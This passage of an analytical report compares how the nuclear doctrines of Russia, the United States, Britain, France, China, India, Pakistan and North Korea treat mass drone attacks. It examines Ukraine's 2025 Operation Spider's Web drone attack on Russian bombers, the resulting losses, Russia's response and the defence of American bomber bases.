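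The condition depends on the size of the launch, not on whether the drones coordinate. Several hundred drones launched together on preset routes might meet it, but forty drones that coordinate an attack on an airfield from just outside its fence would not.

Paragraph 19(c) covers that smaller attack better. It applies to enemy actions affecting "critically important state or military infrastructure" whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, and it has changed little since 2020. It does not require a particular type of weapon, a minimum number of weapons or a border crossing. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute translates the action as a "strike", but the Russian word, *vozdeystvie*, is broader and could also cover jamming or a cyberattack. A dozen drones that knock out an early-warning radar might meet this condition. An attack on bombers is a less clear case, because Russia's other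 nuclear forces could still respond. Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones hit its bombers.

Under paragraph 19(d), Russia might also use nuclear weapons against conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to Russian or Belarusian sovereignty or territorial integrity. The previous condition, set in 2010, covered only Russia and required a threat to the very existence of the state. PISM and several of the Russian experts agree that the change lowers the declared threshold. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, notes that the 2014 military doctrine, which is still in force, contains the older condition, so Russia now has two official thresholds for a conventional attack. A long drone campaign against refineries and power stations would probably fall under paragraph 19(d), because it is the only paragraph that could cover damage that builds up over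 months.

Russia also widened the range of countries it might retaliate against. Paragraph 11 treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with the "participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack. Dmitry Stefanovich, another of the Russian experts, says this removes the non-nuclear state's "nuclear immunity". Because Ukraine relies on many kinds of American, British and French help, Moscow could describe almost any large Ukrainian drone raid as a joint attack.

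The 2024 edition also drops the word "exclusively" from the earlier edition's description of nuclear weapons as "exclusively" a means of deterrence, as translated by CNA (2020), an American research organisation. This points the same way, but it is weak evidence because the 2024 edition still describes nuclear use as an extreme and compelled measure.

### Real threshold or intimidation

Dmitri Trenin, a Russian strategist, reads the clause on massive air attacks literally. He writes in comments for the Russian International Affairs Council that a massive attack with missiles or drones, whatever their capabilities, will be sufficient grounds for a nuclear strike. He also says that Russia revised the document to intimidate its enemies and deprive them of "any illusions of impunity". He sees these purposes as linked because enemies have to believe a threat to be frightened by it.

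PISM considers intimidation the main purpose of Russia's revised nuclear doctrine. Putin signed it less than two days after media reports that the United States would let Ukraine fire American ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia. Russian officials had justified the revision partly by saying that earlier threats had failed to stop Western aid. PISM also points out that Russia had not responded with nuclear weapons to Ukraine's drone strikes deep inside Russia or its seizure of part of the Kursk region.

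Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, returned to the subject in a law journal in November 2026. According to *Медведев назвал условие для упреждающего ядерного удара* (Rutkovskaya, 2026), published by the Russian state news site Vesti, he wrote that massed non-nuclear air attacks that could cause industrial, ecological or social disasters in effect raise the question of pre-emptive nuclear use. This goes further than the 2024 text, which lists attacks on environmentally hazardous sites as a risk, not as a condition for nuclear use. He then cited the older, stricter standard of a threat to the existence of the state, but added "unacceptable damage" as an alternative.

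Medvedev also wrote that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike possible. He added that Russia weighs whether its response would be proportionate to the damage, according to *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Medvedev's article was meant to make Western governments stop Ukraine's drone and missile strikes. According to a Ukrainian summary of the institute's assessment, *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), he admitted that Moscow had so far seen no "direct necessity" for nuclear use. Four days before his article appeared, Putin had joined Presidents Trump and Xi in affirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

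Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks the published conditions have also restrained Russia. After Putin's threats in February 2022 drew protests from much of the world, Russian officials cited the conditions to show that they did not plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Later that year Russia stated that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation". Other governments could then compare each threat with the conditions and see that none had been met. The 2024 edition makes this harder because nobody outside the Kremlin can say whether an attack is "massive" or a threat "critical".

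Russia's clause on massive air attacks is probably a real threshold for a large NATO attack, because Russian officers could not tell which of the hundreds of approaching cruise missiles and aircraft carried nuclear warheads or were heading for missile silos. The clause has served only as a threat against Ukraine's drone raids, and not a very effective one, since the raids have continued. Russia's restraint shows that these raids did not reach its threshold, but not where that threshold lies.

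### The United States

The American government defines the attacks that might justify nuclear use by their effects and targets, without naming weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, issued under the first Trump administration, limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on American, allied or partner civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The list was explicitly not exhaustive. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, points out that the 2010 review also referred to extreme circumstances but gave none of these examples.

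A drone attack on American B-2 bombers at their base in Missouri would be an attack on nuclear forces. Whether it was "significant" would depend on the damage. The United States has only nineteen B-2s, so losing two would remove about a tenth of the fleet but a very small part of the nuclear arsenal. Even after a significant attack, the government would only consider using nuclear weapons.

The Biden administration narrowed the wording in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which set a "very high bar" for nuclear use and said that nuclear weapons were needed to deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The review dropped the list of examples, so the policy sounds more restrained but is also vaguer. An attack that crippled American nuclear command would presumably still fall within that range.

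Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy* quotes Biden as saying, near the end of his time as vice president, that deterring or retaliating against nuclear attack should be the "sole purpose" of the arsenal. As president he decided against this policy. The 2022 review says that both a sole-purpose policy and a no-first-use pledge would carry an unacceptable risk, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that "could inflict strategic-level damage". It adds that some allies are particularly vulnerable to such attacks. The review does not mention swarms, but its reasoning could apply to them if they became capable enough.

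Both reviews also include a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and comply with it. If such a state sent a swarm against an American base, a nuclear response would break the promise. The 2018 review therefore reserved the right to adjust the promise as "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies" developed and spread. The 2022 review has no such reservation.

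The second Trump administration decided in 2026 not to produce a formal posture review. The Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Under Secretary Colby, who leads the review, described part of the work as a fresh look at employment guidance, the instructions commanders use to prepare nuclear plans. He said the results would not be public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore change its plans for responding to a non-nuclear strategic attack without announcing the change.

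Colby and Admiral Correll of Strategic Command say that declaratory policy has not changed, presumably meaning from Biden's 2022 wording, the most recent formal version. But the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that in March Colby told senators the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good". An adversary planning to attack American warning radars can't be sure whether the explicit 2018 warning still applies. This uncertainty may help deterrence, but it could also lead an adversary to underestimate the risk.

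### Britain and France

Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT. In the Integrated Review of March 2021, the government reserved the right to reconsider this promise because of weapons of mass destruction or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact". The 2015 version of the reservation mentioned only weapons of mass destruction. The added phrase fits swarms unusually well, although it does not name any weapon. Neither the 2023 update nor the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 withdrew the reservation, and it appears to still stand.

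The British reservation lets the government review its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, but it does not threaten a nuclear reply. It does not apply to Russia, because Britain has made Russia no such promise. For nuclear-armed countries, Britain says only that it would consider using nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. Kallenborn argues that an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction. That would give Britain a reason to invoke the reservation, but the British government has not adopted his argument.

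French presidents say they would use nuclear weapons to defend the country's "vital interests", a term they deliberately leave undefined. President Chirac came closest to addressing non-nuclear attacks in 2006, when he warned that leaders who used terrorist means against France, or considered using weapons of mass destruction, could face a conventional response or one "of a different kind". President Macron repeated in 2020 that France might first deliver a single nuclear warning to an attacker who had misjudged its determination.

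In March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base, Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the total. He also offered European allies a larger part in French deterrence, including temporary deployments of nuclear-capable aircraft, but kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for the French president alone. He still did not define France's vital interests, and France prefers to leave attackers unsure what they include. A drone attack on the submarines at Île Longue would almost certainly affect them, but it is unclear whether a drone raid on an allied power grid would.

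Britain and France moved their policies closer together in July 2025, when they declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. They did not say the response would be nuclear, and they did not exclude conventional threats.

### China and India

China has the simplest policy. Since its first nuclear test in 1964 it has pledged not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances". Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear reply to any drone attack, even one that destroys Chinese nuclear missiles.

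Some Chinese officers have questioned whether China's no-first-use pledge should apply if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A 2004 textbook for the missile forces discussed lowering the nuclear threshold if an enemy threatened conventional strikes on nuclear facilities. In 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if American precision weapons struck its territory. The Foreign Ministry described this as his personal opinion, and the government has kept the pledge. An exception for attacks on nuclear forces would make such attacks riskier for an enemy, but China would lose the diplomatic benefit of an unconditional promise.

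American officials doubt that China would keep its no-first-use pledge under serious pressure. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the viability of its nuclear forces or command. The entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces adds to the risk. The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so an enemy that sent drones against DF-26 launchers to protect its own ships might destroy nuclear weapons without intending to.

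Xi did not settle the matter when he met Trump and Putin in November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) quotes him repeating that countries should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons. The three leaders agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits or other specific steps. Their officials could use the dialogue to discuss which attacks on nuclear forces each side would consider intolerable, if they are willing to be that frank.

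In its January 2003 policy, India pledged to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, but kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. That exception could cover a swarm that sprayed nerve agent, but not one that carried explosives. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh cast some doubt on the pledge in 2019 by saying that what happens in future would depend on circumstances, but India has not formally changed it.

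### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan has published no full doctrine, but it refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first because it wants them to offset India's larger conventional forces. The best-known account of its thresholds comes from Khalid Kidwai, a general who was running its nuclear planning staff when he spoke to two Italian physicists around the start of 2002. He said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. These conditions depend only on the effects of India's actions, so drones that destroyed most of the air force on the ground would meet one of them, just as bombs or missiles would.

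In the fighting of May 2025, India and Pakistan used drones against each other, and India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night. Both governments treated the raids as conventional attacks, which suggests that such raids do not meet the threshold for nuclear use. The drones did limited damage, however, so the episode is a poor guide to how Pakistan would respond to a more destructive attack.

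North Korea has published the most permissive conditions for nuclear use. Its September 2022 law allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on the country's leadership or nuclear command, or a "fatal" military attack on important strategic targets. In both cases, North Korea may also use them if it judges that such an attack is imminent. The law also allows nuclear use to take the initiative in a war or to respond to a catastrophic threat to the state.

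The same law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. North Korea probably had in mind South Korean plans to kill Kim Jong Un with missiles and special forces, but small drones that can find and follow individuals could be used for the same purpose. North Korea might mistake a reconnaissance flight for the start of such an attack. In October 2024 it accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets, and it responded with threats but did not attack.

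### Poseidon and human control

Russia has gone furthest in adding an autonomous vehicle to its nuclear forces. Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo designed to cross an ocean and attack ports or coastal cities. Putin announced it in March 2018, and in October 2025 he said that a test vehicle had launched from a submarine and run on its reactor. At 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres, so it is too slow for a surprise attack on missiles. Its likely purpose is to retaliate against cities and ports in a way that American missile defences could not stop.

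Poseidon must navigate for days with little or no contact with its owner, because radio signals travel poorly through seawater. It is a single expensive vehicle carried by a specially built submarine, and nothing public suggests that several of them would coordinate as a swarm. A person would choose its target before launch, unlike with the autonomous weapons that worry most critics. Unlike earlier nuclear weapons, it would travel for so long that the war might end before it arrived. A ballistic missile can't turn back either, but it arrives within about half an hour.

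The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover decisions about nuclear use and do not prevent a government from mounting a nuclear weapon on a vehicle that steers itself.

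The US Air Force has nevertheless been reluctant to fly nuclear missions without a crew. It designed its new B-21 bomber so that it might one day fly uncrewed, but General Robin Rand, then head of the bomber force, said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard for nuclear missions. A crew can report a fault, question a strange order or turn back.

Russia has made no comparably detailed commitment. Under the Russian Foreign Ministry text, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system that could pass launch orders to surviving missiles if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would still have to act before the system sent those orders. North Korea's automatic strike clause is harder to reconcile with human control, although the law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing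 orders would carry out the strike.

### How each state's policy treats a mass drone attack

The table assumes that the drones carry conventional explosives.

| State | Main public statement | Status of a mass drone attack | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Fundamentals, 2024 | Named | The launch must be "massive" and the drones must cross the border; general words cover attacks that disrupt a nuclear response |
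| United States | Posture review, 2022; officials say policy is unchanged | Covered by general words | The attack must have strategic effects; a promise protects non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT |
| Britain | Integrated Review, 2021 | Covered by general words | Extreme circumstances of self-defence; Britain may review its promise to non-nuclear states because of emerging technologies |
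| France | Presidential speeches, most notably in 2020 and 2026 | Covered by general words | The attack must affect undefined "vital interests" |
| China | No-first-use pledge, since 1964 | Excluded | Some Chinese officers have questioned whether this should include attacks on nuclear forces |
| India | Policy statement, 2003 | Excluded | A major chemical or biological attack would be an exception |
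| Pakistan | No full doctrine; Kidwai's thresholds, 2002 | Covered by general words | Very large losses of territory or forces, or economic or political collapse |
| North Korea | Nuclear forces law, 2022 | Covered by general words | An actual or imminent attack on the leadership, nuclear command or strategic targets |
| Israel | None | Unknown | Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |

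## The 2025 drone attack on Russian nuclear-capable bombers

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched Operation Spider's Web, attacking Russian bomber bases with small drones that it had driven close to the airfields in lorries. The drones destroyed several aircraft belonging to Russia's nuclear forces, just over six months after Russia had widened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons. The operation is probably the best test so far of how Russia applies those conditions.

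### How the drones reached the bombers

The SBU spent eighteen months preparing the attack. According to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the British defence intelligence company Janes, the SBU smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and assembled wooden containers there with roofs that opened by remote control. Lorries carried 117 drones towards five bases: Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo-Severny within a few hundred kilometres of Moscow, and Ukrainka near the Chinese border. The attack on Ukrainka failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

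The attack used first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Janes identified the control software in the released footage as ArduPilot Mission Planner, which can exchange data with a drone over a 3G or 4G phone network. The pilots could therefore have flown the drones from Ukraine over Russian phone networks. The software can also fly a drone to preset points without a pilot. Janes thinks the pilots probably took manual control near the airfields to steer each drone into a particular aircraft.

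Accounts differ on how much the drones did by themselves. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says that some drones lost their signal, switched to a planned route with the help of artificial intelligence, and set off their warheads automatically on reaching a specific target. This suggests that autonomy was a backup for lost signals. In *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie say that the drones located their targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Pavel Podvig, interviewed for Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), said that the pilots reportedly chose the targets.

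The attack used massed drones, despite the word "swarms" in the CSIS title. Nobody has reported that the drones exchanged information or divided the aircraft among themselves. Such coordination would have helped mainly if Russia had shut down the phone network, because the drones would then have had to divide up the targets without their pilots.

### How many aircraft Russia lost

The SBU says it hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them beyond repair. Ukrainian government sources later gave a figure of "at least 13" destroyed, according to CSIS. Janes compared video from the drones with satellite images taken before and after the attack, and counted far fewer certain losses:

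| Aircraft | Destroyed | Damaged | Possibly damaged | Counted by New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-95MS heavy bomber | 7 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Tu-22M3 (Backfire) bomber | 4 | 1 | 5 | No |
| A-50 radar aircraft | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| An-12 transport | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 8 | |

Janes's total of 22 aircraft includes eight that it considered only possibly damaged, but the figure has circulated as a count of wrecks. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, credits Janes with confirming at least 22 aircraft as heavily damaged or destroyed. For some aircraft, video shows a drone arriving but satellite images show no clear damage. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* suggests that some drones did not detonate or did not start a fire, and that the images may be too coarse to show smaller holes.

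American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, according to StratNews Global's *Russia To Repair Warplanes Hit In Ukrainian Drone Strikes*. In the same article, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, insists that the aircraft were only damaged and Russia will restore them. Satellite photographs of burnt-out bombers at Belaya, published in TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*, make his claim hard to believe.

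Later work has not changed the estimate much. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still puts the loss at seven Tu-95s destroyed and one reportedly damaged. The SBU also listed the Tu-160, Russia's other heavy bomber, among the types it hit, but *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) found no sign of a destroyed Tu-160 in the satellite images or videos. The best estimate is eleven bombers destroyed, seven of them heavy bombers.

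### The losses as a share of Russia's forces

President Zelensky claimed that the attack had destroyed or damaged 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. That matches 41 aircraft out of a fleet of about 120. But the SBU's count of 41 includes radar aircraft, transports and a tanker type, none of which carry cruise missiles.

Hoffmann assumed that Russia lost about twenty strategic bombers, which he estimated was at least 18 per cent of the fleet. That percentage implies a fleet of about 110, which must include Backfires. CSIS counts 126 bombers (55 Backfires, 58 Tu-95s and 13 Tu-160s). The eleven that Ukraine certainly destroyed are 9 per cent of that total.

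New START, then still in force, covered the Tu-95 and the Tu-160 but not the Backfire, whose status Washington and Moscow had disputed since the 1970s. By the treaty's definition, Russia lost seven of its roughly 67 strategic bombers, or 10 per cent. The Stockholm institute SIPRI counts about 60 after the attack, which is consistent with that loss.

Bombers are a small part of Russia's nuclear force. Hoffmann puts Russia's strategic delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers together) at about 700, so losing even twenty bombers would remove less than 3 per cent of them. However, 700 was the ceiling set by the New START treaty, and Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 540. Seven bombers are 1.3 per cent of that total.

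There is no sign that Russia lost any warheads, since its bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 warheads are stored at bomber bases and nearly 1,600 are deployed on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. Destroying every Russian heavy bomber would have left those missiles intact.

The attack hurt Russia's conventional war more than its nuclear deterrent. Most air forces have a large part of their bomber fleet under repair, but Hoffmann points out that the destroyed aircraft were not in maintenance and that some had fuel aboard, so they were probably about to fly. *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) cites a Financial Times estimate that the drones destroyed or damaged about 20 per cent of the long-range aircraft ready for operations. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95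 or the Backfire. By Starchak's figures, it builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing seven would take at least seven years.

### The attack under Russia's nuclear doctrine

Two of the five conditions in paragraph 19 of Russia's 2024 doctrine did not apply, because Ukraine launched no ballistic missiles and used no weapons of mass destruction. Paragraph 19(e), on massive air attacks, fits badly because the drones took off beside the bases without crossing a border, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s thickest “red line” just went up in smoke* (2025) points out. Paragraph 19(d) requires a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and Podvig sees no such threat in the loss of some bombers thousands of kilometres from the front.

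Experts disagree about whether the attack met the remaining condition, paragraph 19(c), which covers actions against critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Dahlgren and MacKenzie write that it did. Podvig says that the attack did not endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, since bombers would play "at best a supporting role" in a retaliatory strike.

The doctrine does not specify how much an attack must disrupt Russia's nuclear response to permit nuclear use. Dahlgren and MacKenzie are right if any reduction in the response is enough, though some of Ukraine's earlier raids on bomber bases would then have qualified too. If an attack must put the response as a whole in doubt, Podvig is right, and an attack on bombers alone could never qualify while the missiles survived. Podvig's reading seems better because the doctrine is meant to protect retaliation, and bombers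 contribute little to it. Even under the looser reading, the doctrine permits nuclear use but does not commit Russia to it.

Russia could also have invoked paragraph 11, on joint attacks, by blaming Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters. Ryabkov hinted at this when he urged London and Washington to stop further escalation. British and American officials said they had not known of the operation in advance. Podvig doubted that Ukraine had needed American intelligence, because "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the bombers were there.

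### What Russia did

Russia's Defence Ministry said that its forces had repelled the attacks in three regions, but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in Murmansk and Irkutsk. On 4 June, Russian officials said that military options were "on the table" (The Moscow Times, 2025). In public that day, Putin blamed Ukraine for deadly bridge bombings but did not mention the bombers. He told President Trump by telephone, however, that Russia would have to respond. When reporters asked how, his spokesman answered, "As and when our military deems it appropriate", according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Confirms Putin Raised Retaliation to Ukraine’s Airbase Attacks* (2025).

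Russia responded with a conventional attack on Kyiv using 400 drones and 40 missiles. It had launched 472 drones at Ukraine on the night before Spider's Web, so its retaliation was about as large as a raid it had already carried out for other reasons.

Dahlgren and MacKenzie found that Russia had reacted more strongly to earlier attacks when Ukraine used Western weapons. Russia's Defence Ministry issued only routine statements after Ukraine destroyed Backfire bombers with its own drones in 2023. But after Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Russia launched the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads. They expected more nuclear threats after Spider's Web if Moscow decided that the West had helped. Russia did blame the West, but it made no comparable nuclear gesture in the days that followed.

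### Whether nuclear deterrence failed

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argued in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026) that the most important fact about the attack was that it could happen at all. Russia had warned that conventional attacks on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, and Ukraine attacked them anyway. In her view, Ukraine tested this ambiguous warning and found that Russia was more cautious than the warning suggested. The timing supports her view, because Ukraine began planning the operation about a year before Russia revised its doctrine and went ahead despite the revision. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, describes the revision as part of an effort since 2023 to make Russian nuclear threats credible again.

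Gottemoeller sees the same failure elsewhere. Iran and its allies have fired missiles at Israel, and in March 2026 Iran targeted the plutonium-producing reactor at Dimona. India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025. She concludes that deterrence by punishment is weakening and that nuclear powers should spend more on deterrence by denial, especially short-range air defences around their nuclear bases. She also thinks that threats nobody carries out are dangerous, because they either weaken the deterrent or create pressure to use nuclear weapons to make the threats credible. She makes an exception for Russia and NATO, which have both avoided a direct fight. She also proposes pledges not to attack nuclear sites.

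One objection is that nuclear weapons have never reliably prevented conventional attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Her newer cases are more striking because some of the targets were nuclear facilities or forces. But she describes the Russian threat as covering any attack on strategic assets, which is broader than paragraph 19(c). The narrower the threat, the less evidence Ukraine's attack provides about whether the threat was empty.

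Hoffmann thinks Russia probably didn't see its second-strike capability as threatened. Russia relies on submarines and mobile launchers for retaliation, and probably doesn't expect its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war. He therefore considers an attack on bombers less escalatory than one on other nuclear forces. He writes that if Ukraine destroyed a missile submarine in dock, Russia would see it as crossing an important threshold. One submarine carries sixteen missiles, more than twice as many delivery vehicles as the seven lost Tu-95s.

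Starchak reaches a similar conclusion from how Russia uses its bombers. They have in practice become conventional weapons since Russia began firing conventional cruise missiles from them, first in Syria and then in Ukraine. He thinks the doctrine is aimed at the United States and that attacks like this one, in a local conventional war, will not provoke a nuclear response. This is plausible for the bombers, but it would be a poor basis for predicting Russia's response to attacks on silos or submarines, which have no conventional role in the war.

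Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, takes the attack as evidence that analysts exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation. Many had argued that a country would feel overwhelming pressure to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, perhaps before it knew the extent of the damage. Russia either felt no such pressure or resisted it. Massa adds that drones might one day help the United States to threaten China's growing nuclear arsenal, so that the United States would need fewer new nuclear weapons. But he also says that a state might well use nuclear weapons to stop the destruction of a large part of its arsenal. Drones that could threaten China's arsenal would create that risk, and Russia's restraint over seven bombers is little evidence that China would hold back.

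Russia's restraint in June 2025 has two possible explanations. Its threat may be empty, so that it would not use nuclear weapons even after much worse damage, or its threshold for using them may be higher than the loss of a few bombers. Only a far more destructive attack could show which is right. The case does show that a conventional attack on nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear war.

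The threat may also have partly worked, by making Ukraine avoid more sensitive targets. Podvig thought Ukraine had been careful to attack only bombers that took part in raids on its cities, and had left the Tu-160s alone. He suspected Washington had earlier advised Kyiv to be careful with certain targets. But the evidence for restraint is thin. The SBU says it hit Tu-160s, and Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has used them to launch missiles in the war. One of the lorries was also heading for Ukrainka, one of two bases where Russia probably stores nuclear weapons for its bombers.

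### How Russia changed its bases

Before the war Russia kept its heavy bombers mostly at Engels, in the south-west, and Ukrainka. Ukrainian drones began to hit Engels in 2022, so the air force moved some aircraft to Belaya and Olenya, where drones launched from lorries attacked them in 2025. The air force had few alternatives. Starchak writes that only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have the 3,000-metre runway that the bombers need, and that only four were suitable as permanent bases.

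The bombers stood in the open even though New START allowed hangars, contrary to some claims on social media. Starchak says that Russian commanders had discussed shelters since 2022 but built none. They assumed that fear of a nuclear response would protect the bombers, and they worried that hangars would slow take-off and tie the aircraft to fewer bases. Days before the attack, officials showed the defence minister a model of a half-open fabric hangar, which would not have stopped a drone.

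In satellite images taken since the attack, Kristensen and colleagues have seen a large majority of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka and only one or two at each of the other main bases. Russia has scattered its Tu-160s more widely, and sometimes keeps three near Anadyr, in the far north-east. Ukrainka is far beyond the reach of most drones launched from Ukraine, but concentrating the Tu-95s there makes the base a more attractive target for drones launched from a lorry nearby.

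Constant air patrols would protect the bombers but wear out aircraft and crews. Russia could instead keep some bombers on the ground ready for immediate take-off, but Starchak considers this virtually impossible because Russia has too few warning satellites and no radars abroad. Better missile warning would not help against drones, because missile-warning satellites would not detect them. A drone launched from a lorry five kilometres away and flying at 100 kilometres an hour would arrive in three minutes.

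Russia might also accept the loss of bombers and add missiles instead. Starchak warned in 2025 that it could do this without inspections, and New START has since expired.

### American bomber bases

The United States has 65 nuclear-capable bombers, 46 B-52Hs and 19 B-2s, according to SIPRI. Their home bases are Barksdale in Louisiana, Minot in North Dakota and Whiteman in Missouri. The new B-21 will eventually add more bases, but for now drones launched from a few lorries could reach most of the fleet.

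An official at US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, called Spider's Web "utterly eye-opening" in August 2026 and said the command's leaders still discuss it, according to the Washington Examiner's *STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’* (2026). A second official said the command was looking at defences against drones "from both a policy and capability lens", according to the drone news site DroneXL. Neither official named a programme or the new legal powers that defenders might need. In March, the command's head, Admiral Correll, had told Congress that autonomous weapons were among the technologies changing the character of war (The Washington Times, 2026).

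That same month unidentified drones flew over Barksdale for a week. A briefing document described several waves of 12 to 15 custom-built drones that resisted jamming and flew over sensitive areas, including the flight line, where the bombers park. After an official briefing, Senator Bill Cassidy said there had been only five unauthorised flights, one of them by a hobbyist. By April nobody had publicly identified who flew the other four. Even the lower count is worrying, because observers on the ground can't distinguish a reconnaissance flight from the first drone of an attack.

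The US Air Force already had counter-drone systems around its strategic bases in June 2025, according to General Thomas Bussiere, then head of its bomber and missile command. But in August 2026 Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, deputy head of the command that defends North America, said it could not defend the United States against a swarm launched from inside the country, because he lacked the sensors to see one forming and might have nothing to shoot it down with.

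Shelters are the simplest protection. Small Wars Journal's *Cheap Drones, Priceless Targets* (2025) estimates that a hardened shelter costs $8 million to $9 million and takes two to three years to build. At that price, sheltering all 46 B-52s would cost about $400 million. The real cost would probably be much higher, because the estimate is based largely on shelters for smaller aircraft and a B-52 has a 56-metre wingspan. The B-2s at Whiteman already have permanent shelters. In the past decade, China has built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters, while the United States has built only 22. Crews can hang nets in hours or days, but nets protect less than shelters and need constant repair.

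Interceptors can be worth firing at much cheaper drones because the bombers they protect cost far more. The US military's Coyote interceptor costs about $130,000, while an attack drone may cost $500. Firing one Coyote at each of the 117 drones in Spider's Web would have cost about $15 million, far less than a single bomber. The harder problem is keeping enough interceptors ready at every base at all times, against an attack that may last only minutes.

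Jamming is cheaper, and a base that could block mobile phone signals for several miles around would have disrupted the main link the SBU used. Jamming would not stop drones that are controlled through a fibre-optic cable or navigate autonomously.

American commanders also face legal limits that Ukrainian ones do not. Civilian aircraft use the airspace above Barksdale, so anyone who shoots down a drone there has to consider other aircraft and where the debris will land. Dahlgren and MacKenzie write that defences at home require new legal authority and coordination between the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the aviation regulator and local governments.

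The Air Force could also reopen Cold War bases and spread the bombers out. An attacker would then need more teams to destroy the same number of aircraft, but the Air Force would have more bases to guard. Massa recommends backup airfields and airborne alert for a crisis or war, with hardened shelters in peacetime. Keeping fuelled bombers near the runway, ready for take-off with nuclear weapons aboard, would be riskier because a small drone could start a fire that scattered plutonium across the base.

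## Whether swarms could find mobile missiles and submarines

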